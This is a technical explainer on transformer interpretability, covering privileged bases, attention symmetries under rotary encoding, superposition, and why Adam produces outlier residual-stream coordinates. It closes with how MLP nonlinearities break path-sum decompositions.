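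Coordinate labels can be stable in practice even though they are arbitrary. Sweeney compared models fine-tuned from the same base model and found that nearly all coordinates had kept their positions. The labels did not carry over between models from separate training runs, and no relabelling of all the coordinates matched one such model to another.

### Queries, keys and values

Heads have similar symmetries of their own. The earlier trick of inserting an invertible matrix M and its inverse between W_V and W_O also works for queries and keys, if one replaces W_K with M W_K and W_Q with (M^{-1})^T W_Q. The attention score stays the same because M^{-1} and M meet in the middle:

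(W_Q x_i)^T M^{-1} M W_K x_j = (W_Q x_i)^T W_K x_j.

Normalisation doesn't restrict either symmetry, because it acts before the head computes its queries, keys and values. So the individual entries of these vectors have no fixed meaning. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026), these changes and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of a standard attention layer, except at unusual weight settings.

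Rotary position encoding, which most current models use, takes away much of this freedom for queries and keys. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A score then contains an extra matrix Θ between the query and the key, which depends on how far apart the two tokens are:

(W_Q x_i)^T Θ W_K x_j.

M and M^{-1} now sit on opposite sides of Θ, and they cancel only if M commutes with Θ at every distance. Tran and colleagues show that M must then rotate and rescale each pair separately, which leaves two free numbers per pair. For a head with 64-dimensional keys, M has 64 free numbers, compared with 4,096 for a general 64-by-64 matrix. Rotary encoding isn't applied to the values, so any invertible matrix can still transform them.

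Many models also let several heads share one set of keys, and those heads must then share M. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates that the combined effect, in a layer with 32 heads, eight sets of keys and 128 numbers per key, is to reduce the query-key freedom from 524,288 numbers to 1,024.

### Which activations have a privileged basis

The table below follows the classification that Elhage and colleagues gave in 2021, with rotary encoding added. Their own models did not use it.

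| Activation | Privileged basis? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens (one-hot) and logits | Yes | Each coordinate is one vocabulary entry |
| Attention patterns | Yes | Each coordinate is one position |
| Neurons | Yes | The activation function acts on each coordinate separately |
| Residual stream | No | Adjacent weights can absorb a rotation |
| Outputs of heads and MLP layers | No | They use the stream's coordinates |
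| Values | No | W_V and W_O can absorb any invertible matrix |
| Queries and keys | No, but rotary encoding singles out pairs of coordinates | W_Q and W_K can absorb a change that respects the pairs |

The tables in the path sum map tokens to logits, both of which have a privileged basis. The attention patterns that weight the tables also have coordinates with a known meaning. The spaces without a privileged basis all lie between the tokens and the logits, and their coordinates don't appear once the matrices are multiplied together.

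### Three senses of "privileged"

The 2021 definition is about architecture, and one can test it algebraically by checking whether the weights can absorb a change of coordinates. Researchers also call a basis privileged in a statistical sense when a trained model's activations behave differently along the axes than along random directions, and testing this requires measuring the activations. A feature pointing in a random direction spreads over all d coordinates, and each one receives roughly 1/√d of its length. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates that is about 3%, so no single coordinate should stand out.

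Architecture can produce this statistical pattern. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested activation functions built around different axes from the usual ones, and the networks' activations clustered around the new axes. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists normalisers, initialisers, regularisers and optimisers among the other things that can single out directions. The residual streams of trained transformers contain outlier coordinates that the architecture gives no reason to expect, and in 2023 Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimiser caused them. The definition of a privileged basis therefore now usually covers the training process as well as the architecture.

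In the statistical sense, a privileged basis is a property of how a model's weights are written down, not of the function they compute. Folding the normalization gains of a model with outlier coordinates into its weights and then rotating its residual stream at random spreads the outliers across all the coordinates without changing the model's predictions.

In the functional sense, a direction is privileged if it matters more to the model's behaviour than other directions do, whether or not it lines up with a coordinate axis. The evidence comes from changing the stream along different directions and comparing the results.

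### Two hard cases

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described a "privileged" set of internal representations in Claude models. The researchers found them with the Jacobian lens, which gives each vocabulary token its own direction in the residual stream at each layer. Each direction is a row of W_U J_l, where J_l is the average Jacobian for that layer.

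These directions are not a basis because there are more tokens than dimensions, so many different combinations of them give the same stream vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only combinations of a few directions with no negative weights, and call the resulting set of vectors the J-space.

The researchers call the J-space privileged for two main reasons. Its directions connect more broadly to the weights of earlier and later components than other directions that represent something. And when the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but did worse on tasks that need several steps of unwritten reasoning.

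None of this contradicts the claim that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotate the stream by R, the average Jacobian becomes R J_l R^{-1} and the unembedding becomes W_U R^{-1}. The reading of the rotated vector is then

(W_U R^{-1})(R J_l R^{-1})(R x) = W_U J_l x,

the same as before. The directions turn with the stream, and so do their connections to the weights. A random rotation would erase outlier coordinates but leave the J-space and its role intact.

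Guda makes a weaker case in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He started from the unembedding direction of whichever token the model predicted, removed it, and ranked the remaining directions by how much the stream varied along them between prompts. He then scrambled one group of directions at a time while ten models continued short stories. Scrambling the group that varied most changed the first token in 64% of the continuations. Scrambling the next group typically changed the text after about five tokens, and scrambling 12 random directions changed it after about 23.

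Guda argues that the ranking should be called privileged because it predicts when and how the output changes. But scrambling the directions that vary most also changes the stream the most, so we would expect early effects whether or not the predicted token is a special starting point. Guda acknowledges that the random directions are an imperfect comparison and suggests repeating the analysis with other tokens as the starting point.

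Every trained network depends on some directions more than others, so if a greater effect on behaviour were enough to make a direction privileged, every trained network would have privileged directions. The J-space findings are stronger than this, because they compare J-space directions with others that also represent something. But they concern a set of directions, not the coordinate axes, so it is clearer to keep "privileged basis" for the architectural and statistical senses.

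### Axes, meanings and superposition

A privileged basis gives researchers a reason to look at individual coordinates, but it doesn't guarantee that each coordinate means one thing. Elhage and colleagues had good reasons to expect readable neurons in MLP layers. The activation function favours the axes, and the hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, which leaves more room for each feature to have its own neuron. But they struggled to work out what most neurons responded to, except for a group about 5% of the way through the model that often responded to sets of short phrases with similar meanings.

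Directions can be meaningful without a privileged basis. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the Jacobian lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Each word corresponds to a direction that mixes many coordinates, so someone looking at one coordinate at a time would probably have missed both.

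The leading explanation for unreadable neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. Three features can share a plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), f_3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

A component can check for the first feature by taking the dot product of the stream with f_1. The result is 1 if only the first feature is present and −0.5 if only the second is, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. The scheme works well when the features rarely occur together. If the first two occur at once, the dot product is 0.5, so the component reads the first feature at half its strength.

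Superposition is easy to confuse with the lack of a privileged basis, because in both cases a single coordinate responds to several features. The difference is that under superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own coordinate. Suppose a model has only two features, along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each coordinate responds to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so rotating by 45 degrees gives each feature its own coordinate. No rotation can do this for the three features above, because rotations preserve angles and a plane can't contain three mutually perpendicular directions.

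The residual stream's axes have no built-in meaning. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it, so Elhage and colleagues expect its contents to be in superposition. Even the best choice of axes would then leave several features on the same coordinate. The activation function fixes the axes for neurons, but superposition can still make one neuron respond to several unrelated features.

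## Why trained models favour some residual coordinates

Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, found that in large transformers a few residual-stream coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. This is unexpected because neighbouring weights can absorb any rotation of the residual stream, so a large feature should spread over all the coordinates. These outlier coordinates make quantisation, which saves memory by storing each number with fewer bits, less accurate. If one value in a vector is 60 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit scale that reaches 60 has steps of about 0.47, so every other value rounds to one of five levels.

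In 2023, Elhage and colleagues asked why the outliers line up with the coordinate axes. A model might well need some very large features, but that wouldn't explain the alignment. To investigate, they reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. They ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had between 20 and 60, and the number increased with depth.

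### Measuring alignment with the axes

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a measure that needs none. They chose kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. For a vector with d coordinates x_j and mean μ, it is

κ = [(1/d) Σ_j (x_j − μ)⁴] / [(1/d) Σ_j (x_j − μ)²]².

Gaussian numbers have a kurtosis of 3. Some researchers subtract the 3 and report excess kurtosis.

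Suppose the stream has no privileged basis, so every feature points in a random direction. A standard way to draw a random direction is to sample d independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the resulting vector, so each feature adds roughly Gaussian numbers to the coordinates. Sums and multiples of independent Gaussians are also Gaussian, so the whole vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. A much higher value, averaged over many tokens, means that features line up with the axes. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out such alignment, because each coordinate could carry its own feature with Gaussian values. Elhage and colleagues think this is unlikely because they expect many features to be absent from most tokens.

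For example, suppose a vector has 1,000 coordinates, one equal to 30 and the rest Gaussian noise with variance 1. The squares average (999 + 900)/1,000 ≈ 1.90. The fourth powers average (3 × 999 + 810,000)/1,000 ≈ 813, almost all of it from the one large coordinate. The kurtosis is about 813/1.90², or 225. A random rotation preserves the vector's length but spreads the 30 over all the coordinates, shifting a typical one by about 0.95, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

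Kurtosis also depends on the width of the stream. Raising the outlier from 30 to 300 gives a kurtosis of about 978, but no single outlier can push it past 1,000, the number of coordinates. With ten equal outliers, the limit is about 100. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, use the one-outlier model to predict that kurtosis will grow in proportion to width. Kurtosis is therefore good for detecting a privileged basis but risky for comparing the size of the effect between models of different widths.

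In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3. Applying a fixed random rotation to the same vectors brought it to almost exactly 3, as the argument implies.

### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm could not be the cause of the heavy-tailed activations, even though it is the only operation in the forward pass that treats the stream's coordinates separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with single-gain RMSNorm, which has no preferred axes. The new model performed as well as the old one, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, slightly heavier.

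Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding as the cause instead. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a very small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits. A model might therefore do better by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But the random rotation described earlier, which spreads every feature across all the coordinates, barely changed the trained model's loss, so the finished model can predict accurately without its original axes.

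That left the possibility that rounding matters during training, when gradients also vary greatly in size. The researchers tested this by training two models with built-in random rotations, which they drew once at the start and kept fixed.

The first model applies the same rotation R to every layer's output before adding it to the stream, and applies the inverse of R whenever a layer reads the stream. With exact arithmetic the two would cancel and training would be unchanged, so any difference would have to come from rounding in the stream. The loss matched the baseline's, and the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. But after the inverse rotation, the vectors that the layers read had tails about as heavy as the baseline's. The outliers thus line up with the coordinates of the weights, not with the coordinates in which the computer adds up the stream, which is strong evidence against the rounding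 explanation.

In the second model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers' weights share a set of coordinates. Again, the loss matched the baseline's and the stream's kurtosis was about 3. This time the inputs to the MLP layers had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in the early layers. One layer alone seems able to produce only a weak effect, and large outliers seem to develop when many layers write in the same coordinates.

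Elhage and colleagues considered Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, the most likely cause among the remaining operations that depend on the axes. They said they had not proved this, since a mechanism nobody had thought of could also be involved.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training algorithm, moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for its gradient and v for the square of its gradient, and moves the weight by

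η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients are always small has a small v, so it moves about as far as a weight whose gradients are large.

Squaring each coordinate is what ties Adam to the axes, as Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains. If Q is a rotation and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, then in general

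Q(x ⊙ x) ≠ (Qx) ⊙ (Qx).

Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1. On the first step √v equals the size of each gradient, so with ε ignored Adam's step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (7.14, −7.00) and the step becomes (1, −1). In the original coordinates this step is (1.41, 0), so the second weight doesn't move. SGD would step along (10, 0.1) in both cases. Adam's behaviour stays the same only under rotations that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs, because reordering doesn't change the squared values and squaring removes the signs.

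Rotating the residual stream also rotates the gradients of all the weights that read from or write to it. An SGD run rotates with them, so if the initial weights have no preferred direction, SGD cannot favour the coordinate axes. Singh proves that SGD has this symmetry with or without momentum (a running average of the gradient), as do two newer optimisers, Muon and Shampoo. Adam lacks the symmetry, so it can favour the axes. RMSProp, Lion and several others also lack it.

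Singh also tested this in transformers, but he rotated the queries and keys inside each attention head, not the residual stream. He trained pairs of small models on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair initially computed the same function, but one had a random rotation applied to each head's W_Q and W_K, which cancels in the attention scores. After a single step with Adam, the two models' logits differed by about 10,000 times more than those of a control pair that differed only by tiny random noise. By the end of training, the product W_Q^T W_K differed by 56%. With SGD, the rotated pair stayed as close as the control pair. This confirms that Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinates even when the loss doesn't, but it doesn't show that this dependence produces outliers in the residual stream.

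Broken symmetry also doesn't explain why a few coordinates grow so large. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) gives part of the explanation for coordinates that become extremely large at one token, usually the first. Training normally includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a coordinate stays large only if the gradient keeps rebuilding the weights that write to it. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradient's relative push on the weights behind the largest coordinates was about 0.0001, far below the decay rate of 0.01, so by this measure raw gradients alone could not have kept those coordinates large. But these small gradients are persistent, and Adam divides them by the square root of v, its running average of squared gradients, which is very small here. After this division, the push exceeded the decay for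 the large coordinates but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones.

Which coordinates a trained model favours seems to be a matter of chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds, and no coordinate was among the top three in more than one run. The leading coordinates emerged at about step 4,000 of 143,000 and stayed ahead for the rest of training. This is what one would expect if the architecture treats all coordinates alike and training amplifies small initial differences between them.

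### Training without Adam

A direct test is to train the same architecture once with Adam and once with SGD and momentum. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD. SGD reached the same loss but needed about 16 times as many steps, so this test is practical only for small models.

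Kaul and colleagues compared more optimisers on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model. RMSProp keeps Adam's average of squared gradients but drops the average of the gradients themselves. The researchers also designed a new optimiser, OrthoAdam, which takes three steps for each parameter:

1. It multiplies the gradient by a random orthogonal matrix, chosen at the start and then fixed.
2. It computes Adam's averages and the resulting update in the rotated coordinates.
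3. It rotates the update back and applies it to the weights.

Perplexity, in the last column of the table, is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Optimiser | Mean kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

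The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. The SGD model with momentum reached a better perplexity than the Adam model, so poor training doesn't explain its low kurtosis. Momentum matters much less than scaling updates by squared gradients, since RMSProp without momentum produces large outliers, while SGD with momentum produces hardly any. OrthoAdam is the most informative comparison because it differs from Adam only in the coordinates it uses.

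All five models had two other changes, however. They used an RMSNorm with a single gain, and they replaced the attention softmax with a version called softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator:

exp(s_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(s_j)).

An ordinary softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no position is relevant, and heads tend to put the surplus on the first token, which is called an attention sink. With softmax-1, the weights can all be near zero. When Kaul and colleagues went back to the ordinary softmax, kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose from 3 to 323. It was 381 with a separate gain for each coordinate and 188 with LayerNorm. So changing the optimiser removed the outliers only when the architecture changed as well.

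Per-coordinate gains give training another way to treat the axes differently, so the last two results are not very surprising. The softmax result is easier to understand when the first token is separated from the rest. The next table gives mean kurtosis for longer training runs of two 130-million-parameter models.

| Changes | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
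|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Softmax-1 only | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outlier coordinates are separate phenomena with separate causes. Their GPT-2 results mostly support this. Softmax-1 lowers the kurtosis at the first token but not at the other tokens, where OrthoAdam mainly lowers it. The Llama 2 results don't fit as well. OrthoAdam alone has almost no effect, but combining it with softmax-1 removes nearly all the outliers, so the causes seem to interact, at least in that architecture.

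### The part played by normalisation

LayerNorm's separate treatment of coordinates doesn't cause the outliers, but normalisation of any kind may encourage them. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found large outliers with every type of normalisation they tried, including one with no trainable parameters. They then built a block without the usual normalisation layers. To keep training stable, it scales down each layer's output and normalises only the queries and keys. A 7-billion-parameter model with this block matched the loss of a standard model over 6 billion training tokens. Its kurtosis peaked below 10, compared with over 600 for the standard model.

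These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because He and colleagues first compute each coordinate's root mean square over many inputs, then take the kurtosis of those d numbers without subtracting their mean. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when all coordinates have the same root mean square.

They also varied the optimiser in a 125-million-parameter model. The table shows the average kurtosis for a standard block and for the block without normalisation layers.

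| Training settings | Standard block | Without normalisation layers |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, default settings | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| No dropout, higher learning rate | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| Same, with a larger ε | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP in place of Adam | 5.1 | 1.2 |

A larger ε makes Adam's step sizes more alike across weights, so Adam behaves more like SGD. SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it computes from the gradients and updates during training. These coordinates rotate with the gradients, so SOAP doesn't depend on the original axes the way Adam does. SOAP cut the standard block's kurtosis by a factor of 12 compared with Adam at the same learning rate, and also gave the best perplexity. He and colleagues attribute extreme outliers to the combination of normalisation and an optimiser that adapts each coordinate separately.

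An identity in their paper suggests how the two could combine. Put the stream vectors for n inputs into a matrix and scale it so that its squared entries average 1. Then

(sum of squared dot products between inputs) = n²d × kurtosis + (sum of squared dot products between different coordinates).

When the inputs' vectors become more alike, the left side grows, so at least one term on the right must grow too. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the worst outliers (kurtosis above 1,000) was also the layer where different inputs looked most alike, with an average similarity above 0.8. That is close to the rank collapse that Dong et al. described. But a rotation leaves the left side unchanged, so similarity between inputs can't determine how the total divides between the two terms on the right. That division depends on the axes, so an optimiser that works coordinate by coordinate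 can affect it. He et al. found that the link between similarity and outliers does depend on whether the optimiser works this way.

### Mixed evidence on Muon

Muon averages the gradient of each weight matrix over recent steps, factors the average as U S V^T (its singular value decomposition) and replaces the diagonal matrix S with the identity, so the update is U V^T. Rotating the residual stream by a matrix R changes the gradient of a matrix that writes to the stream to R U S V^T and the update to R U V^T, which is the old update rotated. Muon's update rule therefore doesn't favour any coordinate axes, and unlike SGD it trains language models quickly.

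In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and measured an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After quantisation to 4 bits, their model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The method adds only 2% to training time. The result shows that outliers aren't an unavoidable result of scale, but it doesn't show how much Muon contributes, because the method also uses a single-gain RMSNorm and an extra learned projection after the embedding.

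In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) compared six optimisers on the same architecture. They measured outliers at the input to the model's final linear layer, dividing the largest absolute value in a vector by the median absolute value. Muon gave the lowest ratio, as its symmetry would suggest, but Shampoo, which has the same symmetry, gave the highest. One possible reason is the architecture, OLMo 2, which normalises each layer's output before adding it to the stream. Such designs can have a privileged basis whatever the optimiser. The researchers also measured at only one point, near the output, whereas He and colleagues measured throughout the stream.

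The Muon models had fewer outliers but were not easier to quantise. Vlassis and colleagues took 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same loss and quantised them to 4 bits. The Muon model averaged 47.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for Adam and 63.9% for Shampoo. The researchers explain that the largest value in one layer predicts little about how rounding errors build up over many layers. Accuracy after quantisation is therefore a poor substitute for measuring outliers directly.

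*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Muon and Adam in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight tasks, slightly lower with Adam on two and about equal on the other two. This is weaker evidence about where outliers come from, because a model may already have them when fine-tuning begins.

### Does Adam need the standard axes?

Elhage and colleagues found that models train just as well with rotations in the residual stream, and concluded that the outliers are a side effect. But Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, found that GPT-2 small learned noticeably more slowly with Adam when its parameters were rotated. The rotated model also learned more slowly than one trained with AdaSGD, a variant of Adam that uses one shared value of v for all the weights.

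Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, show that the result depends on which weights the rotation mixes. A global rotation, which mixes weights from the entire model, slowed GPT-2's training by 16% and an image transformer's by 96%. Rotating within each layer did less harm, and rotating only among the weights in one column of a matrix did less still. Rotating only among the weights in one row did none, and GPT-2 even improved slightly. (With the stream as a column vector, a row holds the weights that feed one output of the matrix, and a column holds the weights that leave one input.)

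| Experiment | What the rotation mixes | Effect on training with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, shared rotation | Stream coordinates, in the same way for every layer | None |
| Elhage and colleagues, independent rotations | Stream coordinates, differently for each read and write | None |
| Kaul and colleagues, OrthoAdam | Gradient entries within one parameter | Perplexity of 26.8 instead of 26.6 |
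| Maes and colleagues, by row | Weights that feed the same output | None, or a slight gain |
| Maes and colleagues, global | Weights from the whole model | 16% slower for GPT-2 |
| Xie and colleagues | Model parameters | Slower than AdaSGD |

Rotations of the stream are among the mildest of these. Changing the stream's coordinates mixes a reading matrix's weights only within each row and a writing matrix's weights only within each column. It never combines an embedding weight with an MLP weight, as a global rotation does. The earlier example with gradients of 10 and 0.1 shows why such mixing is harmful. Adam gave both weights equal steps before the rotation, but afterwards the large gradient dominated both coordinates and the second weight stopped moving. Maes and colleagues observed the same effect in GPT-2, where a global rotation made the values of v more alike and so left Adam less variation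 to adapt to.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Adam benefits from treating different groups of weights differently, but it doesn't seem to need any particular axes for the residual stream. One small discrepancy is that Maes and colleagues saw some slowdown from rotating within columns, while Elhage and colleagues, whose independent rotations also mix columns, saw none after the first billion tokens of training.

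Some rotations help Adam. Maes and colleagues sped up GPT-2's training by rotating each layer's weights into coordinates derived from the singular value decomposition of its gradient, and they updated these coordinates every 200 steps. SOAP also derives its coordinates from gradients. So the standard axes are better for Adam than random ones, but they are not the best available.

### By-products or working parts?

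If models train equally well without outlier coordinates, the outliers could be pure by-products. Kaul and colleagues lean towards this view because the same coordinates are large whatever the input, which suggests they don't represent anything about the text. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to shrink the outliers during training, argues that the dominant directions in the weights carry meaning but that their extreme size is mostly an artefact of the optimiser.

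Removing the outlier coordinates from a trained model can make its predictions less accurate. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They ran each model on 50,000 Wikipedia passages and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% on at least half of the passages. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers. In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 outlier coordinates to zero lowered next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, whereas removing 36 random coordinates out of 5,120 changed it by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

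In five of the eight models, the outliers favoured common tokens. Removing them from Pythia-12B increased the number of distinct tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When the researchers kept only the outliers and set everything else to zero, the model predicted "the" for almost a third of the passages. They also split each logit into the part from the outlier coordinates and the part from all the others. When Pythia-12B correctly continued a passage with "States", the outliers still added about 5 to the logit for "the", but the other coordinates added more to the logit for "States". The outliers supply a nearly constant preference for common words, which the other coordinates override when the context favours a different word.

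Outlier coordinates don't promote common words in every model. Removing them hardly affected accuracy in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. In StableLM-12B, removing them lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2% but made the predictions less varied, not more, so the outliers there must do something different. Macocco and colleagues also note that earlier researchers had found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted common words more often without its outliers. Pythia-12B already overused words such as "the" and "of" at step 500 of its training, when it had only one outlier coordinate. The outliers became responsible for this preference later, at around steps 3,000 to 4,000.

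The accuracy figures may overstate how much the outliers contribute. A coordinate that is always near 50 works much like a bias, and setting it to zero produces a vector unlike any the unembedding received in training. Setting it to its average value would be a fairer test of whether its variation carries information.

The extreme values at the first token have a different role. McClendon and colleagues summarise earlier work in which these values acted as built-in attention biases, giving heads somewhere to put unwanted attention. When researchers added explicit bias parameters, the extreme values never formed. A large vector at the first token may also help with training. Many later positions attend to that token, so it accumulates a large gradient, which normalisation divides by the size of the vector.

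McClendon and colleagues tested this second idea in a 51-million-parameter model by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the vector's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 whichever coordinate they removed. Removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%. The benefit therefore comes from the length of the whole vector, which a rotation preserves.

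The same applies to the preference for common words, which depends on the dot product between the stream and the unembedding. Rotating both leaves that product unchanged. Neither job requires a few coordinates to be much larger than the others. A model can need a large, nearly constant vector in its stream while the optimiser determines whether that vector lies along a few axes or spreads over all of them. This would explain how OrthoAdam, combined with softmax-1 and a single gain, could remove the outlier coordinates from Kaul and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model without making its predictions worse.

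## What MLP layers do to the path sum

The nonlinear function in an MLP layer prevents the whole computation from tokens to logits from being written as a sum over paths. The computations before and after that function can still be written as path sums.

### Paths into and out of a neuron

Take a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, and leave out biases and normalisation. Let W_I be the MLP layer's first matrix, with one row per neuron, and W_O^m its second, with one column per neuron. (The m distinguishes it from a head's W_O.) The MLP layer reads the same stream that the unembedding reads in an attention-only model, so Elhage and colleagues expand its input in the same way, with W_I in place of W_U. Before the nonlinear function, the neurons at position i have the values

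a_pre = W_I W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_I W_OV^h W_E) t_j.

A neuron's row in W_I W_E shows how much each possible current token raises or lowers the neuron's input. The neuron's row in W_I W_OV^h W_E shows the same for each token that head h might attend to. With 12 heads and a vocabulary of 50,000, a neuron has 13 × 50,000 = 650,000 of these weights.

Elhage and colleagues compare this to a convolutional network, in which a neuron has a separate set of weights for each relative position. An MLP neuron here has a separate set for each head. If a head always attends to the previous token, its set is exactly what a convolution would use for that position. A head that attends to the previous verb is similar, but the position changes with the text.

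The output side is simpler. After the last MLP layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, so each neuron's column in W_U W_O^m lists how much one unit of its activation adds to every logit, up to the final scale. This is true of the last MLP layer in a model of any depth. In the one-layer model, the same MLP layer is both first and last, so we can write out the whole model:

logits = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j + W_U W_O^m σ(a_pre).

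The first two terms are the attention-only path sum. The third adds the neurons, where σ is the nonlinear function.

In a deeper model, a neuron's input also includes paths that start at earlier neurons instead of tokens. The virtual weights W_I W_O^m describe the direct connections between two MLP layers, and attention heads between those layers add further tables.

### Where the sum stops

Suppose two paths feed a ReLU neuron. One adds 2 to its input and the other adds −1.5, so the input and output are both 0.5. Applying ReLU to each path separately gives 2 and 0, which sum to 2. We could apply an activation function f to each path separately and always get the same total only if f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b, and the only continuous functions with that property multiply their input by a constant.

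We can still divide the 0.5 between the two paths, but the answer depends on the rule we choose:

| Rule | Path adding 2 | Path adding −1.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply ReLU to each path alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove each path in turn and record the change | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Add the paths one at a time and average over both orders | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| Replace ReLU with multiplication by output/input, here 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

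The last two rules both give the right total but assign different contributions to each path. The model's weights don't determine which split is correct, so neither path has a uniquely defined contribution. All four rules give the same answer for a linear function, so the problem doesn't arise in an attention-only model with frozen attention.

This prevents the path sum from explaining the two thirds of an ordinary model's parameters that are in MLP layers, as well as those in the many attention heads that interact with these layers. But these parameters don't necessarily account for the same share of the model's behaviour, and some attention circuits found in small models also appear in full-sized ones. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads, which mostly rely on K-composition with a previous-token head, as in the two-layer models.

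### Keeping the MLP layer whole

It is tempting to expand the model anyway and let each path be nonlinear. If a is an attention layer and m an MLP layer, a one-block model turns the stream x into

x + a(x) + m(x + a(x)).

In the last term, m receives the sum of x and a(x). A "residual expansion" would rewrite this term as m(x) + m(a(x)), making the model a sum of four separate paths. This repeats the ReLU mistake for a whole layer instead of one neuron. One can draw the model as a tree, with a separate copy of each component for every route that uses it, but the branches for x and a(x) meet before m acts, so the output isn't a sum over branches.

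Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, repair the expansion by adding a remainder. They approximate a nonlinear block around each incoming path with a truncated Taylor series, take a weighted average of the approximations, and put whatever is left into the remainder. In the simplest version, the ReLU neuron with equal weights gives ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 and a remainder of −0.5. Weights of ¼ and ¾ give 0.5 and no remainder. (The method assumes smooth functions, and ReLU has a corner at zero, but the arithmetic is the same.)

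The rewritten model matches the original exactly when the remainder is included, but adding terms to the Taylor series doesn't generally shrink the remainder to zero. The expansion also isn't unique, because the user chooses the weights. Chen and colleagues therefore present it as a way to rewrite a model rather than approximate it.

They also used individual terms to guess what components do, then removed those components to check. The relevant logits always fell, but by very different amounts. Removing an MLP layer that seemed to promote the endings "-ing" and "-ity" in Llama 2 7B lowered their logits by 9.69 and 11.93. Removing an attention head in OLMo-7B that seemed to complete phrases such as "into account" lowered the logit by 0.0001, which is too little to confirm anything about the head's role.

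### A transformer with 23 edges

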